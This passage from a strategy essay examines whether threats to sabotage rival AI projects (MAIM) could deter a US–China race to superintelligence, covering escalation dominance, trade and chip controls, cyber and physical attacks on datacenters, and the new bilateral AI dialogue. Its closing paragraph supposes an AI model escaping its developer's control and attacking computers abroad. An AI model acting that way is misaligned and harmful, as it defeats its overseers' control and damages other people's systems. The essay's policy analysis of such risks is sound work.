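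The two-level game described earlier fits this situation closely if the demand is a bid for superintelligence, the response in kind is sabotage and the escalation is military retaliation. A state that would back down at the military level cannot credibly threaten sabotage, however skilled its hackers are. A builder with escalation dominance could therefore proceed, and MAIM would restrain only the weaker side.

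Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this objection, but a commenter beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, who refers to the paper's authors as "we," concedes most of it. The commenter calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it a plausible but destabilizing option for a state that wants to escape MAIM.

I would add two limits on what superiority can do for the builder.

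Escalation cannot undo sabotage that has already worked. In the game, a Defender that concedes at the last move gives the Challenger what it demanded, but a ruined datacenter is not restored when either side backs down. Retaliation could still punish the saboteur, stop further attacks or wreck the saboteur's AI project to keep it from taking the lead. Military superiority should therefore help the builder more against sabotage that a rival has to keep up for months than against a single crippling attack.

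The saboteur may also have more at stake. Suppose it values avoiding nuclear war at 100 and avoiding subjugation at 50. By the critical-risk formula, it should accept up to a 33 percent risk of war to stop the project. If it thinks the project has only a 20 percent chance of leading to subjugation, its stake falls to 10 and the risk it should accept falls to about 9 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on what governments believe about superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think either might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if the other's AI were evidently improving itself at explosive speed. If so, the threat of sabotage would be most credible when little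 time remained to carry it out.

### Would the fear of sabotage stop a race?

Even a credible threat might not deter a rival. In a RAND commentary on the proposal, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state would lose its AI program whether it stopped the program itself or suffered a maiming attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, likewise argued that an attack would do too little harm to stop a dedicated rival.

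Let V be the value of reaching superintelligence, q the chance of getting there despite sabotage, and c the extra harm a state suffers if rivals wreck its project, compared with stopping voluntarily. The state does better by racing if qV is greater than (1 − q)c. If c is zero, any chance of success justifies racing. If V is 100 and q is 10 percent, the state prefers to stop only if c exceeds about 11.

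Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that insists on racing. Rivals can steer the state toward safer methods by tying their threats to especially risky ones, above all an intelligence recursion. Protecting the project would divert resources from research. A state that hardened its project and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that, in practice, any state facing these pressures would race at any cost.

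The point about risky methods is sound. If rivals threaten sabotage only in response to a recursion, a state that refrains keeps its datacenters, its commercial AI and its human-led research. A state that goes ahead could lose all of these, which makes c large. The RAND objection is much stronger against a threat to stop advanced AI altogether.

Against a state that has carried on despite sabotage, the "sober next steps" can only be moves up the ladder. MAIM then depends on punishment as well as denial, and the builder again has to consider which side would fare better at the next rung.

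The reply also lowers the standard for judging the proposal. Earlier in 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had described a world in which no power would dare try to seize a strategic monopoly. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja hoped that MAIM would hold off destabilizing projects "for some years" while states moved toward a regime they could verify. This goal is easier to defend and probably closer to what threats of sabotage could achieve.

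### Red lines and warning time

A state has to notice a rival's recursion before it can stop it. Critics complained that MAIM had no clear red lines, meaning stated thresholds that would trigger a response if crossed. Wildeford and Delaney warned of "salami slicing," in which a state moves toward superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis worried that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to react after it began.

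Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AIs autonomously engineering the next generation is a usable red line, and that in most projections this process would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that line proved too late, inspection and monitoring could support earlier ones. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unclear, but nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid.

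They are right that a red line can be somewhat vague. But the power grid is a poor comparison, because everyone would notice a blackout, while a recursion would take place inside a company's computers. It might also have no obvious first day. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI merely assists, but in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the role of AI coding agents was arguably already an early stage of the process. There may be months between heavy assistance and full autonomy when two governments could honestly disagree about whether anyone had crossed the line. The months or years of warning are a forecast about something that has never happened, and a government could not safely stake its survival on the average projection.

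In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would struggle to follow each other's progress. Chips and datacenters are relatively easy to count, but new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less than leading American ones, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts, in many laboratories at once. Spying to monitor a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

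Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service and mistake this for a race to build superintelligence. That error could lead to sabotage and retaliation. In the opposite case, the analysts miss a real breakthrough and China gains an unassailable lead. Each government would know that the other faced the same uncertainty, which could tempt both to attack early.

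Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their inspections and declared ladders would reduce it. But a policy of sabotaging suspicious projects changes what a government does with a false alarm, even if critics sometimes blame MAIM for fears that superintelligence would cause anyway. A government without such a policy might respond by spending more on its own AI, while a government with one has already prepared an attack and told its rival to expect it. Inspections would help a great deal, but they require cooperation that a threat of sabotage may make harder to get. The reply therefore shows that MAIM with good verification would be safer than an unregulated race, but not that MAIM would be safer during the years before verification existed.

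### Hardening instead of exposure

The RAND critics have since developed alternatives that reverse MAIM's rule against hardening. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that whichever state reached superintelligence first could prevent any later attack. He proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI programs, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, conceal and protect their AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience central in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and they add that the United States should prepare to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

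Whether this is wiser than MAIM depends mostly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects a thousand incremental steps, with some fields of science and warfare changing years before others. Then no one step would give either country total dominance, and protected AI projects would give both governments less reason to panic. He acknowledges that a single profound threshold could change this.

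A sudden recursion inside a hardened project would be the worst case for his approach. Even if espionage revealed it, covert sabotage and cyberattacks might no longer stop it. The rival would then have to accept the result or turn to physical attack and broader hostilities, where the balance of military power would matter most.

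## Whether the United States or China would hold the advantage

Neither country has the advantage at every level of a contest over AI. The United States has far more compute, the hardware used to train and run AI, and is better placed to attack a rival's datacenters. China did well in the trade fight of 2025. Both countries can do serious damage by hacking. The United States has many more nuclear weapons, but it could not count on surviving a nuclear war with China.

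### Trade and supply chains

In April 2025 Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, thought Beijing had no good reply, because China sold Americans about five times as much as it bought from them. He said the Chinese were "playing with a pair of twos," according to The Geopolitics' *The High Cost of “Easy Wins” in the US-China Trade War*.

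Adam Posen, president of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance, writing that "it is China that has escalation dominance in this trade war." In a Foreign Affairs essay summarized in China Daily's *Trade wars to cost US dearly, warns Peterson Institute researcher* (2025), he predicted that the American economy would suffer more. He argued that a country with a trade surplus loses sales, while a country with a deficit loses goods it may be unable to make for itself.

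The China analyst Kyle Chan replied that neither side had escalation dominance. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, he points out that both governments had already gone far beyond trade measures and that each believed it had escalation dominance. If he is right about those beliefs, the threats could not work well, because an advantage deters only a rival that recognizes it.

The events of 2025 supported Posen's view more than Bessent's. Baldwin (2026), in *When Trump Met Escalation Dominance*, recalls that Trump cut his new tariffs to 10 percent for most countries within a week, under pressure from financial markets, but kept escalating against China. Beijing raised its own tariffs and began requiring licenses to export several rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and missiles. Some carmakers soon ran short. In May each government cut its tariffs on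 the other by 115 percentage points.

In October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month, he and Xi Jinping agreed to a one-year truce in South Korea. China suspended the new controls but kept its April licensing rules. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Both leaders declared victory, but TIME's *How to Win the Economic War with China* (2025) argues that Beijing had gained the advantage.

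China's success fits Kahn's 1965 definition of escalation dominance as an advantage in one region of the ladder. The success was partial, since American tariffs stayed well above their old level and the United States still restricted sales of its best AI chips.

Rare-earth controls do damage faster than chip controls. A factory without rare-earth magnets may stop within weeks, while an AI company without the best chips falls behind over years. Rare-earth controls are therefore more useful for winning a quick concession, but chip controls matter more in a long race to superintelligence. The United States could buy more rare earths from Australia and Canada or relax its environmental rules to mine more at home, but the shortages of 2025 suggest that this would take longer than a trade crisis usually lasts.

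American chip controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to 2–3 months, even as Washington tightened the controls. In December 2025, Trump loosened them by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than the ones it had been selling there.

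The gap in compute is wider. By one recent estimate, China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a country with more chips could run more of them, and a small American lead could grow. Chip controls might then matter most during an intelligence recursion, the stage at which MAIM is supposed to restrain both countries.

### Espionage and cyberattack

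China has more to gain from stealing AI than the United States does, because its companies are behind. They also publish many strong models for anyone to download, which leaves American spies less to steal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that Keith Payne co-founded, argues that China knows it trails in models and hardware, so it benefits from slowing others down while it speeds up. This gives China a motive for sabotage, but not necessarily the ability to carry it out.

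The evidence about attacks on other American infrastructure is better. In 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress had to respond to simulated AI-backed Chinese attacks during a crisis over Taiwan. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank that ran the game, calls for better defenses. It wants Congress to stop relying on short-term renewals of the main law on sharing cyber threat information, and to help pay for security at ports and transport authorities.

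The United States can do similar harm. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection, and experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. But being able to retaliate does not stop the first attack. Under RAND's definition, a country has escalation dominance only if its rival cannot do similar harm in return, and neither country seems close to that in cyberspace.

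The United States has not made clear how it would respond to an attack on an AI company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap in American strategy. It proposes a short, deliberately vague public warning, backed by a detailed and mostly classified plan that could include economic sanctions. Until the United States issues such a warning, Chinese leaders have to guess whether it would treat ruining a private company's training run as an attack on the country.

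An advantage in hacking may also be short-lived. A successful attack often reveals the flaw it exploited, which the victim can then repair. After a few serious incidents, AI companies would probably disconnect their most sensitive systems and screen their staff more carefully. A government that relied on cyberattacks might then have to give up or escalate to physical force.

### Physical attack

States have already attacked datacenters. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain as part of its conflict with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and the fighting was already under way. An attack on Chinese or American territory would be far more dangerous.

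A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how much time such an attack would gain. It assumes that superintelligence requires a certain amount of training computation, after allowing for better software. To calculate when a country would reach that amount, it combines a forecast of global compute with estimates of the country's share and of how fast AI research improves the software. The delay is how much later the country would get there after losing some of its compute.

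The model covers three sizes of attack:

- A minimal attack hits either the largest datacenters or the chip supply chain.
- A medium attack hits both.
- A maximal attack also keeps destroying 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing compute causes little delay, because the country will soon add much more. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and will add 100 this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. If an attack destroys 90 units at the start, the country will have 45 percent less compute than it otherwise would after one year, but only 11 percent less after three.

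An attack on chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if it comes early. By the time superintelligence is close, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs. In the model, no attack in the last year of development delays superintelligence by more than three years.

The victim can make up much of the loss by pooling its surviving compute. Suppose its leading company has a quarter of the national compute and uses 63 percent of that, or about 16 percent of the national total, for research and the rest to serve customers. If an attack destroys 80 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the remainder, all for research, the company's research gets 18 percent of the original total, slightly more than before.

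In the model, pooling compute nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. A smaller attack on the supply chain could even speed up the victim's project. For instance, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving the leading US AI company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

The model's author considers an American strike on China enormously difficult and a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets with a military less able to fight far from home. China also relies on imported Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, so attacking the supply chain would damage its own AI industry. American retaliation would probably leave China further behind than it was before the strike. The calculation assumes that China's share of world compute falls from 14 to 9 percent before the strike, because the United States partly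 closes off imports, smuggling and remote access to chips abroad.

The result could change if several other assumptions are wrong. The model assumes that the victim keeps building datacenters on schedule, but investors and insurers might abandon the business after an attack, which would lengthen the delay unless the government paid instead. Delays would also be longer if the government failed to pool compute, or if software progress depended more on large experiments than the model assumes. If China could make enough advanced chips at home, it would lose less by attacking foreign suppliers, but its own plants would give the United States more to attack. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and attacks on anything except compute and its supply chain.

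Mazarr puts the number of necessary targets in the hundreds, while the model's author expects at least several dozen. By either estimate, a non-nuclear strike on a nuclear power would be a very large operation.

Still, three years could decide a race in which the leader is only a few months ahead, and China would take the lead if only the American project were damaged. Beijing's main difficulty is that the United States could damage China's project too, with better forces and fewer targets to hit. Even a successful American strike would probably only postpone a Chinese superintelligence, and it would give China strong reason to hide and protect its next project.

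### Nuclear forces

At the start of 2025, the United States had a military stockpile of about 3,700 nuclear warheads and China had about 600. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The American lead is therefore shrinking, and a few dozen surviving Chinese warheads could still destroy the largest American cities.

The balance could be different in a regional war. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes an exercise by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, about a war over Taiwan in 2030. China's advantage in non-strategic, or tactical, nuclear weapons limited American options, but this effect disappeared when the two arsenals were roughly equal. This is some evidence that an advantage on the lower nuclear rungs matters, but the exercise does not show that China will have one, because the organizers wrote it into the scenario.

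AI might eventually make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale considers this possibility and countermeasures such as building more nuclear weapons and attacking the AI itself. A government that feared for its nuclear deterrent could therefore have a reason to attack datacenters long before it was ready to use nuclear weapons.

### Would an American advantage deter China or hurry it?

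There is a good case that China would hold back. A physical attack would probably fail to stop the American project, lead to the loss of much of China's own AI industry, and risk nuclear war. Waiting looks much better if Chinese companies are only a few months behind and can keep learning from American ones, legally or illegally.

Chinese leaders may also not think they are in a race for superintelligence. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. It adds that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence. A leader who believed this would see little reason to risk everything on one attack.

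A Chinese government that expects a fight has a reason to start it now if China's share of compute is about to fall and attacks on chip production work best early. American statements could feed the fear of decline. *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says that AI may soon alter the balance of power among nations and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Readers in Beijing could take this as a warning that waiting is dangerous.

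*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states might go to war to secure AGI's benefits for themselves or deny them to rivals. The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI infers from the paper that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become may make them more likely to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reprinted in Argentina, explains that uncertainty might strengthen the pressure for preventive action, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

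Two other RAND projects give more support to the pessimists. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised a simulated American national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged more aggressive action. The participants played American officials, though, and Chinese leaders might weigh the risks differently.

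*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. As an invented example, suppose each country gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each country gains a point by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 2 instead of 3.

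This simplest version cannot test escalation dominance, because neither country can respond to the other's move. Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons," repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. In the example, if the shared danger from every act of sabotage took 2 points from both countries, a country that sabotaged alone would get only 2 points, and each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

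An American advantage probably deters a Chinese physical attack, at least for now. An attack would do the most damage early, when Beijing would have little proof that the American project was a mortal threat. If proof came later, an attack would achieve less. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to believe that the United States was close to superintelligence, that it would use superintelligence to overpower China, and that China could bear the retaliation. The American advantage deters much less at lower levels of escalation, and it may make espionage and covert sabotage more attractive by ruling out the alternatives.

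The stronger country might also be the one to act early. In case China makes a surprise breakthrough, CNAS recommends that American officials use a scenario exercise to work out when and how they would intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Jacob Stokes of CNAS goes further, suggesting that American agencies begin assessing what intelligence would justify military strikes on Chinese datacenters. This would be sensible contingency planning if China were about to gain a strategic monopoly, but it could also convince Beijing that its AI projects are at risk whatever it does, which would weaken its incentive to hold back.

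The United States could try to make its lead less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores ways it could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. These include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities. But rivals would have to be able to check these limits and believe that a later president could not remove them.

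In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from a long stretch of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to miscalculate, so faster development could improve stability by shortening that period. Faster development would leave less time for false alarms, but also less time for inspections or talks, and a country that expected to lose the race would have to decide sooner whether to attack.

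### The AI dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The two governments then discussed it during their trade negotiations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the September exchanges as candid and constructive.

On September 25, as Trump hosted Xi in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents." The name overstates what was agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and that the Chinese announcement simply uses "AI." A few days later, Beijing said it was willing to continue the exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges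 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Progress since then has been modest. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported Bessent's announcement that the dialogue had begun. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described that month's talks as due. Bessent wanted a channel through which each side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

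Some Chinese analysts would favor starting small. A publication from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of an "AI race" makes cooperation look like surrender. It describes sweeping agreements as unrealistic for now and recommends building trust through practical steps, citing Cold War hotlines as a precedent.

A hotline would be most useful in an accident, such as a Chinese or American model escaping its developer's control and attacking computers in the other country. It would help less with a deliberate bid for superintelligence, since a government is unlikely to tell its rival about its own intelligence recursion. After an unexplained failure at a datacenter, either government could use the line to deny responsibility, but the other would still have to decide whether to believe the denial.
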